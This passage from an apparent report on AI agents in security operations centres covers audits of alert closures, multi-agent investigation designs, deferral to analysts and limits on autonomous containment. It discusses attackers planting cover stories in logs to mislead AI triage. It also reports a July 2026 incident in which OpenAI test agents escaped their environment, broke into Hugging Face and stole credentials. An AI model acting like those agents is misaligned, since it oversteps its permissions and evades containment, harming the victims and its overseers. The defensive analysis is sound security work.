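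A SOC can catch more mistakes in an audit of the same size by sampling more heavily from suspicious closures. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of closures were wrong when every search before them had returned nothing, compared with 9% of other closures. But this sample doesn't represent all closures, so the SOC has to weight each group by its share of all closures when it estimates the overall error rate.

In a planted audit, the SOC stages its own attacks and counts how many of the resulting alerts the agent escalates. Suppose there are 60 alerts and the agent escalates them all. If it missed 5% of such attacks, it would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60, so its false-negative rate is probably no higher than about 5%. One miss would raise that limit to about 8%.

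This audit measures the miss rate directly, and it needs far fewer cases because every case is an attack. But the result applies only to attacks like those planted, so sixty website scans provide no information about stolen accounts. Running one script sixty times is also closer to a single test than to sixty. The staged attacks have to come from ordinary accounts and computers, because the agent might recognise the testers' own.

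The two audits partly cover each other's gaps. Random audits can find kinds of attack that nobody thought to stage, and planted ones can expose a high miss rate that random sampling would probably not detect.

### Making reviewers look for themselves

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI.

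Reviewers can still follow wrong AI advice even if they make their own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and replacing 38 correct answers with wrong ones. The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all the assessments, but the AI's advice was right in some of those, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher. Because every expert gave an estimate first, the study can't show how much this step helped.

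In a SOC, the analyst's original judgment needs to affect how an alert is handled. If she first judges an alert malicious but changes her mind after the agent calls it harmless, a fixed rule could still send it to a colleague. The control group in Microsoft's trial called 35% of harmless emails malicious, so applying this rule to every alert would create a lot of work. The rule is better suited to a sample of alerts, or to alerts about important systems, than to the whole queue.

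Another remedy is to show the evidence behind a verdict. In a trial at the security company eSentire, 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months, according to *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) by CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data. SC Media UK reports that only 4% of the analysts' requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. Analysts preferred evidence and context that would help them decide. The trial shows what analysts want from an AI, but not whether getting it makes them better at catching the AI's mistakes.

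Reviewers can miss the AI's mistakes even when they have the evidence. Every analyst in Microsoft's trial had a folder with screenshots, the email's text and a list of its links, but 46% of those who saw the false verdict still missed the attack. According to the research that Liu and Gao review, explanations can also increase over-reliance on the AI, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

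In an experiment with 2,784 people described in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. In many SOCs, an analyst can probably approve a closure with one click but has to write a justification to reopen the alert. Making it as easy to reopen an alert as to approve its closure would be an inexpensive improvement.

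Antipov argues that a good AI investigator should give the analyst the sequence of events, the original records and an honest list of what it could not find out. An example from Microsoft's trial shows why such a list might help. The agent noted that an email's sender had never written before and that the reputation of the sender's domain was unknown, but judged the email harmless because everything else looked legitimate. An interface could present the unknown reputation as an open question, with a link to the search that would answer it. No study has yet tested whether analysts miss fewer attacks with such a list.

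A third option is to cap the number of closures one person may approve in a day. In the invented example from the first section, the imperfect system closes 900 of 1,000 alerts, four of them wrongly. A reviewer who has to review all 900 closures in a seven-hour day has 28 seconds for each. If she spent ten minutes on each, she could review 42 a day.

The evidence for a cap is indirect. In the Cloud Security Alliance's trial, unassisted analysts completed 29% fewer of the expected steps on the second alert than on the first, and assisted analysts completed 16% fewer. The alliance attributes the drop to fatigue, but the two alerts differed, and the second may have been harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure abandoned correct answers no more often than others, at about 7%, but their errors were larger.

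With a cap of 42, the SOC has to decide what happens to the other 858 closures. If the software approves them automatically, an attacker who floods the queue can get a real alert closed unread. The SOC could instead hold the overflow for more reviewers, or close it and record that no person has read it, so that those closures aren't counted as reviewed.

A cap does not make wrong closures easier to spot. In the example, only one in every 225 closures is wrong, so a reviewer who reads 42 a day would see one about every five working days. In Microsoft's trial, one in every 20 emails marked harmless was wrongly marked, and almost half of the participants missed it even though they knew roughly how often to expect it. Reviewers who find the AI right for days on end have even more reason to stop checking. A SOC can measure how many wrong closures its reviewers catch by occasionally adding a staged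 attack with a false "harmless" verdict to each reviewer's queue.

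## Which ways of organising the investigation make wrong closures rarer?

Human reviewers overlook many wrong closures, so a SOC has good reason to want an agent that makes fewer. Researchers have tried requiring stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert, using fixed rules to limit which alerts it may close, and training a system to hand doubtful alerts to people.

### Stronger evidence for closing than for escalating

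The five agent designs in ALERT-BENCH often treated empty searches as reassurance, and none of them had to search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. Tsegai and colleagues built a sixth design, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct this. It gives the same language model three roles:

- The investigator makes up to five searches and then has to commit to a verdict, citing the records that support it.
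- The challenger sees the alert, the records and the verdict, but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict and for missing information that could change it. It cannot search for anything itself.
- The judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It either decides or asks for a specific piece of missing evidence, which starts another round. It has to decide by the third round.

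Ordinary software runs the searches and adds the results to a shared record that the agents cannot overwrite. The record distinguishes a search that failed from one that ran correctly and found nothing.

The judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was complete enough to justify closing. However, its written instructions state the condition for closing more loosely, and allow it to close an alert whose own text shows no sign of attackers' tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. An alert about an intruder who uses a stolen account and ordinary administration tools might well meet that looser condition.

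### Seven logins in three minutes

One alert in the paper was for a successful mail server login by the user rebecca.blake from an address inside the company. The investigator found seven successful logins by the same account from the same address within three minutes. It called the alert an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person and looked scripted. The detection rule also carried a label for attacks that use valid accounts.

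The challenger objected that the record contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company. A mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern, and the rule attaches its label to every successful login. The judge agreed that the record contained no concrete evidence of an attack. It considered the search of the account's recent history complete enough and closed the alert.

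The alert was harmless. But a thief who used the same password on the employee's own laptop could have left the same seven logins, and the judge would have closed that alert too, by the same reasoning.

### What AIDA achieved

The table compares AIDA with Direct-Prompt, the best of the five simpler designs. Both used GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts. Some counts are calculated from the published rates.

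| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed (of 225) | 91 (40.4%) | 7 (3.1%) |
| Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | 1 | 12 |
| Review load | 10.8% | 18.4% |
| Cost per alert | 1.6 cents | 10.9 cents |

Almost all of the higher review load is justified, because 18.0% of the alerts concerned the attack and a perfect system would have escalated all of those. If AIDA kept the same error rates in a SOC where 2% of alerts concern attacks, it would send analysts about 3% of all alerts, and about 63% of the alerts it sent would concern attacks.

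AIDA also ran more searches before closing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 4.8 and 2.3 respectively. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with at least 97 for each of the other designs. Four of those ten ended in a wrong closure, so an empty search was still a warning sign with AIDA.

AIDA's whole improvement over Direct-Prompt came from website scans. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts about directory enumeration and WordPress scanning, while Direct-Prompt caught 133. Each design caught one of the other five attack alerts. Five alerts are far too few to measure a miss rate, but these results give no sign that AIDA is better at recognising attacks other than scans.

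### Which part of AIDA made the difference?

The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the investigator had marked for escalation. If the investigator's verdicts had been final, AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts and escalated 43 harmless ones instead of 12.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed agents one at a time and repeated the test on 300 of the alerts. The counts in this table are again calculated from the published rates.

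| Agents | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger, who decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the judge raised escalations of harmless alerts from one to nine and lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. Removing the challenger changed F1 by only 0.006, well within the margin of error, and cut token use by more than half, so the experiment gives little reason to keep the challenger.

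The investigator alone (first row) missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth as many tokens. Most of the reduction in wrong closures compared with the simpler designs must therefore come from how the investigator works. Its instructions describe closing as the riskier decision, tell it to try other search terms when a search finds little, and warn that a lack of related events does not make an alert harmless. The ablations do not separate the effects of these instructions or show how Direct-Prompt would perform with them.

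The instructions also suit the test, because they say that the alert's own text is often the only evidence of a scan, and almost all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from scans. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same replayed attack. Even so, AIDA's F1 was 0.958, while simply escalating every alert from two detection rules would have scored 0.989.

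### Other models and a second attack

AIDA's results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the full system's results on the same 300 alerts, with counts calculated the same way.

| Model | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
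| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware, matched GPT-4.1, while a model with 13 times as many parameters as Qwen missed 39% of the attack alerts. Extra rounds of investigation helped some models and harmed others. They corrected seven of GPT-OSS's mistakes without introducing any, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 wrong verdicts and made 33 correct ones wrong. A SOC that changes its model therefore has to retest the whole system.

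Tsegai and colleagues then ran AIDA with GPT-4.1, without changing its instructions, on a second replayed attack. This one included an uploaded control program, password cracking and data theft as well as scanning. Of the 337 alerts, 20 concerned the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two harmless alerts. It missed the alert described earlier, where the search was too narrow and neither the challenger nor the judge requested a broader one.

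One miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 25%. Both attacks also come from the same family of public datasets, so the second test gives little evidence of how AIDA would perform on another company's logs and detection rules.

### AIDA and planted evidence

Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA against planted text, although they acknowledge that an attacker might influence the evidence. All three agents read the same record, so a false explanation planted in a log can reach all of them. The challenger checks whether the verdict rests on something in the record, so a verdict based on a false maintenance note in that record would pass.

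The rule for closing might even help an attacker who writes a good cover story, because an agent that needs positive evidence of harmless activity may accept a planted explanation as that evidence. The challenger could ask for confirmation from another source, such as the company's list of approved changes, but only if the investigator can search that source, which it could not do in ALERT-BENCH. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding tools that look up employees' roles, approved maintenance and change records.

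### Fixed rules that limit the model

Canale limits which alerts the model can close, without changing how it reasons. The limits are a deterministic policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model. In the complete system, rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. Other software combines the remaining signals into risk scores, using the linked version of rarity weighting. Alerts that score at least 0.9 go to analysts without the model seeing them. The model, Gemini 4, reads the rest and can close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 90%.

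Canale ran this system for two days in each of three versions of the simulated company, with 209 attacks in total. The software raised alerts about 127 of them, or 61%. The rules sent 102 of those 127 to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so the model's verdicts could affect only 25. The table shows the results for different models in the last position.

| Model | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of the 25 | Share of all 209 attacks kept |
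|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – | 61% |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass of supervised training | 2.2 | 15 | 54% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, two passes of supervised training | 10.2 | 0 | 61% |

Gemini 4 removed two-thirds of the false alarms without missing an attack. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but at least one other alert for each of those attacks reached analysts. Linking people, devices and services spreads the evidence of one attack over several alerts, which gives the SOC more chances to notice it.

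A model that lost 11% of such attacks on average would still have about a 5% chance of losing none of 25. When Canale ran the finished system in three new versions of the company, it kept 57% of attacks, again with 5.8 false alarms a day, but this time the model lost four attacks. The policy made lost attacks rarer but did not eliminate them.

Far more attacks escaped detection before the model was involved. In the first three versions of the company, 82 of the 209 attacks raised no alert. The software detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to adjust the rules, but only 17% (14 of 81) of attacks of new types.

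Canale also measured what each part contributed, and the method of combining signals had the largest effect. In one version of the company, Gemini 4 kept 67% of attacks when it received alerts from the linked method and 37% with rarity weighting alone, both at 3.3 false alarms a day. The limits on risk and confidence kept four attacks that Gemini 4 would otherwise have lost, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Letting high-risk alerts bypass the model reduced model calls by 19% and changed no outcomes, because the limits would have kept those alerts open anyway.

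The confidence rule relies on the model's stated confidence, which can be unreliable. Qwen3-4B stated 90% confidence for every alert, because all its training examples did, so the rule never stopped it from closing one. The Gemini models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Their Brier scores were 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%, and 0.18. The risk limit does not have this weakness, because other software calculates the risk score.

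Canale's system called Gemini 4 about 80 times a day, which cost roughly $1 a day in total. The analysts' time costs far more, since they would open about 91 case files a day for a company of 200 people. Fewer than five of those files would contain no attack, but only because the simulated company suffers an unrealistic 49 attacks a day.

### Seven attacks against the policy

Canale tested the complete system against the adaptive attacker from the earlier experiments. This time the attacker had four rounds to get each attack closed. Only seven attacks were suitable, because the rules sent most of the others directly to analysts. The attacker hid none of the seven. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker could not reach.

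The attacker failed in all seven cases, but that is too few to show that the complete system resists cover stories any better than Gemini 4 did in the earlier test with the same limits. The attacker succeeded in two of 24 cases in that test, and at that rate it would fail seven times in a row more often than not. Even if cover stories succeeded a third of the time, the attacker would still have about a 6% chance of failing in all seven.

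The risk score should still give some protection, because a cover story can change how a model interprets an event but does not lower a score that depends on which rules fired and how often. An attacker would have to keep the score below 0.9 in another way, for example by spreading suspicious steps over several days or making a rule fire so often that its signals lose weight. Canale's test did not cover these methods because its adaptive attacker could only write text.

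### Training a system to ask for help

In both designs so far, people chose the rules for passing an alert to an analyst. A system can also learn when to do so, an approach called learning to defer. One model makes a prediction, and a second decides whether to accept it or hand the case to a person. In the standard version, the second model should defer when

probability that the model is wrong > probability that the person is wrong + cost of asking

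If analysts misjudge 10% of a certain kind of alert, and asking one is 5% as bad as a mistake, the system should defer to them whenever the model has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a SOC would also have to weight missed attacks more heavily than false alarms.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, applied the idea to security alerts. Four conventional classifiers voted on the priority of each alert, from normal to critical. A separate model either accepted that priority or referred the alert to an analyst, and it learned from the analyst's answers which later alerts to refer. The test concerned priorities rather than closures, but an overloaded team may never read an alert given too low a priority.

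The second model earned 9 points for referring a critical alert with the wrong priority and 1 point for referring a harmless alert with the wrong priority. It lost 5 points for referring any alert with the right priority. If it maximised only the immediate reward, it would refer a critical alert when the chance of a mistake was above 36%, and a harmless one when the chance was above 83%. As in Canale's training of a triage model, the choice of points largely determines how cautious the system becomes.

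The experiment simulated 12 weeks of work with 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who could spend 48 minutes of each hour on them. The alerts came from two public collections of network records. For comparison, Jalalvand and colleagues tested a simple threshold that referred an alert only when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. The table shows each system's accuracy on the critical alerts it had time to process.

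| Dataset | Classifiers alone | Simple threshold | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% |

On CICIDS2017, the simple threshold did not help because the classifiers often agreed on the wrong priority. The learned version did better because it compared each alert with those the analyst had already corrected, so it could treat a priority as doubtful even when all the classifiers agreed on it.

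The perfect score covers only 63% of the critical alerts. The analyst ran out of time for the others, so they kept the priorities the classifiers had assigned. Accuracy across both groups is about 86%. In the paper's formula, accuracy is the share of alerts placed in the critical category that belong there, so it does not fall when a critical alert receives too low a priority. A separate count of critical alerts with the wrong priority did fall by 100% on this dataset.

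The simulated analyst was always right because the software took every answer from the dataset's labels. Real analysts make mistakes, and in Microsoft's trial those who worked without the AI missed 17% of malicious emails. A wrong answer would do lasting harm in this system, which stores each answer and applies it to matching alerts without consulting an analyst again.

### When an attacker makes the model confident

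A system that refers uncertain cases to a person offers no protection if an attacker can make it confident in the wrong answer. If a cover story leads the model to classify an intruder's command as a routine health check with high confidence, the alert never reaches a person. Jalalvand and colleagues did not include an attacker who adapts to the system.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked the deferral step, though with images instead of alerts. Their system chose which of several simulated experts or models should identify the object in a picture. Tiny changes to the pictures made it choose badly, and accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%. The experts' answers did not change, so the whole loss came from sending pictures to the wrong one.

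A version trained to resist such changes was 49.8% accurate under the same attack, but only 67.0% accurate on unaltered pictures. These percentages don't carry over to a SOC, because the attack was calculated from the deferral model itself, which an intruder could rarely obtain, and because an attacker can't adjust log entries as freely as pixels. But the experiment does show that an attacker can defeat such a system without deceiving the people it relies on.

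The same paper warns that an attacker could overload an expert by sending them too many cases. In a SOC, this would be another form of alert flooding. In the CICIDS2017 test, the analyst's time ran out even without such an attack.

### Choosing between the designs

The designs make different assumptions, and none has had a thorough test against an attacker.

| | What it assumes about the evidence | Main cost | Tested against an adversary? |
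|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | The searchable records are honest and contain what the agents need | 10.9 cents and 12.7 seconds per alert | No |
| Canale's policy | Dangerous attacks get high risk scores or raise several alerts | Analysts' time for every high-risk alert, plus about $1 a day for the model | Yes, on seven attacks |
| Learning to defer | New alerts resemble those that analysts have already judged correctly | Up to 48 minutes of an analyst's time each hour | Not on SOC alerts |

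These systems' error rates can't be ranked. AIDA's 3.1% is a share of alerts, Canale's figure is a count of four whole attacks lost, and the learned deferral system assigned priorities instead of closing anything. The tests also used different data and attack types.

The designs work at different points in the process, so a SOC could combine them. Fixed rules could first send high-risk alerts to analysts, and an investigator with AIDA's standard for closing could handle the rest. No published test covers this combination. It would probably reduce the harm from mistakes the model makes without being deceived, but a low-risk alert with a convincing false explanation could still pass both checks. To prevent that, the software could accept positive evidence of harmless activity only from records that the account under investigation cannot change.

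## Which responses should the AI be allowed to carry out alone?

A correct verdict stops an attack only if containment follows in time. Some companies therefore want AI to isolate computers and disable accounts without waiting for a person. The objection is that a wrong or manipulated verdict can then cause damage before anyone can intervene.

### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of access.

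In Prophet Security's survey, the median investigation took about 45 minutes, so even an analyst who started at the moment of the break-in would finish after the average intruder had moved to another computer. If the SOC isolates the first computer before then, it may confine the intruder to that machine. If it acts later, it also has to find every other machine the intruder has reached.

CrowdStrike sells software that detects and contains intrusions, so it benefits when customers worry about how fast intruders move. Its average breakout time also excludes, by definition, intruders who never reached a second system.

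The 27-second intrusion is a weak reason to let a language model decide, because a fixed rule on the computer itself has a better chance of stopping an intruder that fast. AIDA, the three-agent design tested on replayed alerts, took 12.7 seconds per alert, which would leave about 14 seconds for the sensor to record the activity, the SIEM to raise an alert and the isolation to take effect. CORTEX, at two and a half minutes, would be far too late.

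### Two weekends in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research, which assessed the agents' behaviour with the research organisation METR, describes roughly 1,200 agents.

The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's technical report with two times from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's account. The later events happened inside OpenAI, where agents were still active a week after the break-in at Hugging Face.

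| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a Hugging Face computer |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator rights over several groups of computers |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | They take their last action, after the security team has cut their network access |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
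| 14:43 | Agents inside OpenAI have used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | They gain full control of the computer underneath their isolated environment |
| 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs |

At Hugging Face, the agents went from one command to administrator rights in under seven hours, and the intrusion continued for another day and a half. At OpenAI, the first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after the alert. Automatic containment could have started much sooner in both cases.

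However, slow approval was only part of the problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted triage flagged the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, so the detection would have come at about the time of the first commands. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, alert-correlation software detected the attack but did not get the operators' attention. noze instead reports that the correlation was missing and that nobody raised the alerts' severity as they should have.

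Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. If a phone call on Saturday afternoon would have been enough, the timeline is as much an argument for better paging as for autonomous containment.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning on 27 June, when its monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had time to decide, but in hindsight their decision looks wrong. A rule to stop every test after such a scan would have prevented this mistake, but it might also have stopped many legitimate tests, because scanning a network is an ordinary step in hacking.

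### What can go wrong at machine speed

An attacker can plant evidence, as in the earlier example where copied malware leads an agent to isolate the payroll server. A wrong action can also cause an outage without any attacker, as when Microsoft Defender deleted harmless shortcuts on customers' computers. High confidence doesn't prevent either problem, and Canale's tests showed how unreliable a model's stated confidence can be.

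The Hugging Face intrusion also shows how much activity an automatic system might react to. By noze's count, the agents carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. If the defenders' software had isolated a machine in response to one in 20 of those actions, it would have isolated 16 of Hugging Face's own machines an hour. Many of those isolations would have achieved little. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones".

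Advocates of faster automation usually have a commercial interest in it. CrowdStrike offers its own AI analyst. Hugging Face, whose business depends on people using the models it hosts, argues that defenders need AI to keep pace with AI attackers. Kaspersky, which sells security products, recommends temporarily blocking or slowing down any user or system that suddenly produces hundreds of errors.

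Some of the doubts about full autonomy described earlier also came from vendors, Kaspersky and Prophet Security. Antipov was concerned that the right response depends on what each machine does. Caution can serve a vendor's interests too, because a customer who approves every action will find it harder to blame the vendor for an outage.

The two sides disagree about which actions an AI may take alone and how an organisation should decide. Hardly anyone on either side wants to automate every action or none.

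### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. Each level except the lowest corresponds to a range of values of an autonomy score, A, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Level | Score A | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
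| 0, manual | about 0 | Nothing; analysts review logs and respond by hand |
| 1, assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and suggests actions |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks alone, such as isolating infected computers, and refers unusual cases to analysts |
| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Handles whole incidents, including recovery, while people audit it |

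The levels apply to tasks, so one SOC can use several at once. Mohsin and colleagues put blocking a known malicious address at 0.8 to 1.0, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown weakness at 0.1 to 0.3. They calculate the score as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk matter. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

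Under this formula, enough trust cancels any amount of risk. If T is 1, the last bracket is zero and A is 1, whether the task is collecting a log or shutting down a hospital's patient records system.

Under this formula, an attacker can also increase the AI's authority by planting evidence. Take the shutdown of a production database, with C at 0.5, R at 1 and both weights at 0.5. If the AI scores 0.8 for explanation, 0.8 for past performance and 0.5 for certainty, and the three count equally, trust is 0.7 and A is 0.775, which is level 3. If planted evidence raises the certainty score to 1, trust rises to 0.87 and A to 0.9, which is level 4. The AI then needs less supervision to carry out the shutdown, even though the shutdown is as dangerous as before.

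The framework's written examples are more cautious than its formula. At level 2, the software isolates ordinary computers on its own but waits for confirmation before acting on a critical server or a privileged account. That rule depends on what the action would affect and applies at any level of confidence.

### Grading by confidence or by consequences

A policy based on consequences limits an agent's authority for each action according to how much harm a wrong action would do and how easily someone could reverse it. High confidence in a verdict cannot raise that limit. A policy based on confidence, by contrast, might let the agent take any action once it is 90% sure.

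The policy can't ignore confidence entirely, because the cost formula from the earlier section requires a probability of attack for every action, even though the threshold is far lower for isolating a laptop than for shutting down a database. A sensible policy uses an action's consequences to decide whether the agent may take it alone, and evidence to decide whether the agent should take it in a given case. The evidence should be facts that software can check, such as whether two sensors fired, rather than the model's own confidence percentage.

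Reversibility is hard to judge because undoing an action may not undo its effects. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account in seconds, but that doesn't undo the failure of an overnight backup that ran under the account. Actions that are harmless one at a time can also cause harm in large numbers, as in the earlier example where isolating 1,000 laptops a day overwhelmed the help desk.

A more serious objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Nobody can recall customer records once a thief has copied them. A policy based only on the harm of acting will require approval for the actions that might stop the worst thefts.

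Requiring approval may even lose more money than it saves. In the earlier example, a needless database shutdown costs $200,000, an ignored attack costs $500,000, and the probability of an attack when both detectors fire is 64%. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts rejected 46% of wrong "malicious" verdicts but also 12% of correct ones. If the approvers were equally accurate, approval would save about $33,000 per decision by preventing needless shutdowns (0.36 × 0.46 × $200,000) but lose about $38,000 by letting real attacks continue (0.64 × 0.12 × $500,000), plus the cost of the delay.

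Judging an email is very different from judging a database shutdown, so these figures are weak evidence about real approvals. But they suggest that an approver should know something the agent does not. The database's owner may know that the heavy traffic comes from a planned migration, whereas an analyst who reads only the agent's summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Four actions in one incident

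The following scheme is illustrative. Its times and standards of evidence are invented, and a real organisation would have to choose its own.

At two in the morning, an administrator's laptop runs a program nobody in the company has used before. Her account then signs in to a server and starts copying customer records from the production database.

| Action | Evidence required | Who approves | When it expires | How it is undone |
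|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more logs | One alert | Nobody | Extra recording stops after 24 hours | Software restores the usual settings |
| Isolate the laptop for 30 minutes | Alarms from two sensors that use different data | Nobody beforehand, but the agent pages an analyst at once | After 30 minutes; the agent may renew it once | The laptop reconnects automatically |
| Disable the administrator's account | A record that the account cannot change, and a failed or negative check with its owner | The on-call analyst | After four hours, unless the analyst extends it | The analyst restores the account with a new password and its previous permissions |
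| Shut down the production database | Theft or destruction visible in the database's own logs, after narrower measures have failed | The database's owner and the SOC's incident lead | Never automatically; both review it every 30 minutes | The owner restarts it by a rehearsed procedure and checks the data |

The unfamiliar program triggers an alert, so the agent starts collecting logs. This is the safest of the four actions, but it still needs a limit, because detailed logging can fill a disk and may capture private data. Logs from a machine that an intruder controls may also contain text the intruder wrote for the agent to read.

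The laptop's endpoint sensor then flags the program, and a separate network sensor detects a connection to an address linked to malware. The agent isolates the laptop but leaves its connection to the SOC open, so analysts can still examine it and end the isolation. If the agent is wrong, the administrator loses at most an hour of network access.

Isolating the laptop does not stop someone from using the account elsewhere. The analyst phones the administrator, using the number in the personnel system rather than one from the alert. She is at home and has not signed in to anything, so the analyst disables her account. If the analyst had not answered his page within five minutes, the agent could have taken a weaker step alone, such as ending the account's open sessions and requiring a new sign-in with a second check.

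Disabling one account may not be enough to stop an intruder. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI used a stolen signing key to create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Responders deleted one administrator account eight hours after an agent created it, but the agents could have made another as long as the key worked. The analyst therefore also has to check which keys and other accounts the intruder could have reached.

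In the example, the copying continues through a second account that a reporting program uses. Blocking that account's access to the database stops the theft without shutting the database down, though some reports will be missing. If the theft continued anyway, the owner and the incident lead could decide together whether to shut down the database. An automatic restart would be dangerous because it might bring the database back while the intruder still had access.

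Because the laptop's isolation expires automatically, an intruder regains the connection after an hour at most if nobody answers the page. On the weekend of the Hugging Face intrusion, a 30-minute isolation at the first command would have ended at 16:37, or at 17:07 if renewed, almost two days before the attack ended. It may be better to keep a machine that others can easily replace, such as one of many identical servers, isolated until somebody reviews the decision. The right default depends on whether a mistaken isolation or a premature release would do more harm.

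### Enforcing the limits

An agent could ignore or misread limits on what it may do alone if they existed only in its instructions. In Shah's tests, an instruction to report findings without carrying out repairs worked on most models but not reliably on Llama 3.3. The permission system therefore has to block forbidden actions, whatever the model writes.

The agent should have narrow permissions instead of an administrator's password. It can send a request, such as "isolate laptop 412 for 30 minutes", to a small program that checks the request against fixed rules and carries it out. The rules prevent the agent from isolating a server or choosing a longer period. Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker gains by stealing the agent's credentials. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

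**Limits on actions per hour.** In the laptop example, a limit of ten isolations an hour would reduce the needless ones from about 1,000 a day to at most 240, and their cost from $2 million to at most $480,000. But an attacker could use up the limit with decoys and then begin the real attack. The agent should therefore page a person when it reaches the limit, and the SOC can reserve some of the hourly isolations for its most important systems.

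**Protected assets.** The program can require a person's approval for any action against listed machines and accounts. The list might include payment systems, backup servers, the log servers the SOC needs for its investigation, and an emergency account for regaining access if the agent locks everyone else out. An intruder who learns what is on the list may hide on those systems, so they need closer monitoring. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and neither should an ordinary administrator's account.

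Each action has to expire automatically, on a timer run by the program rather than the agent. Otherwise, an agent that crashed or ran out of computing budget would leave its last action in force indefinitely.

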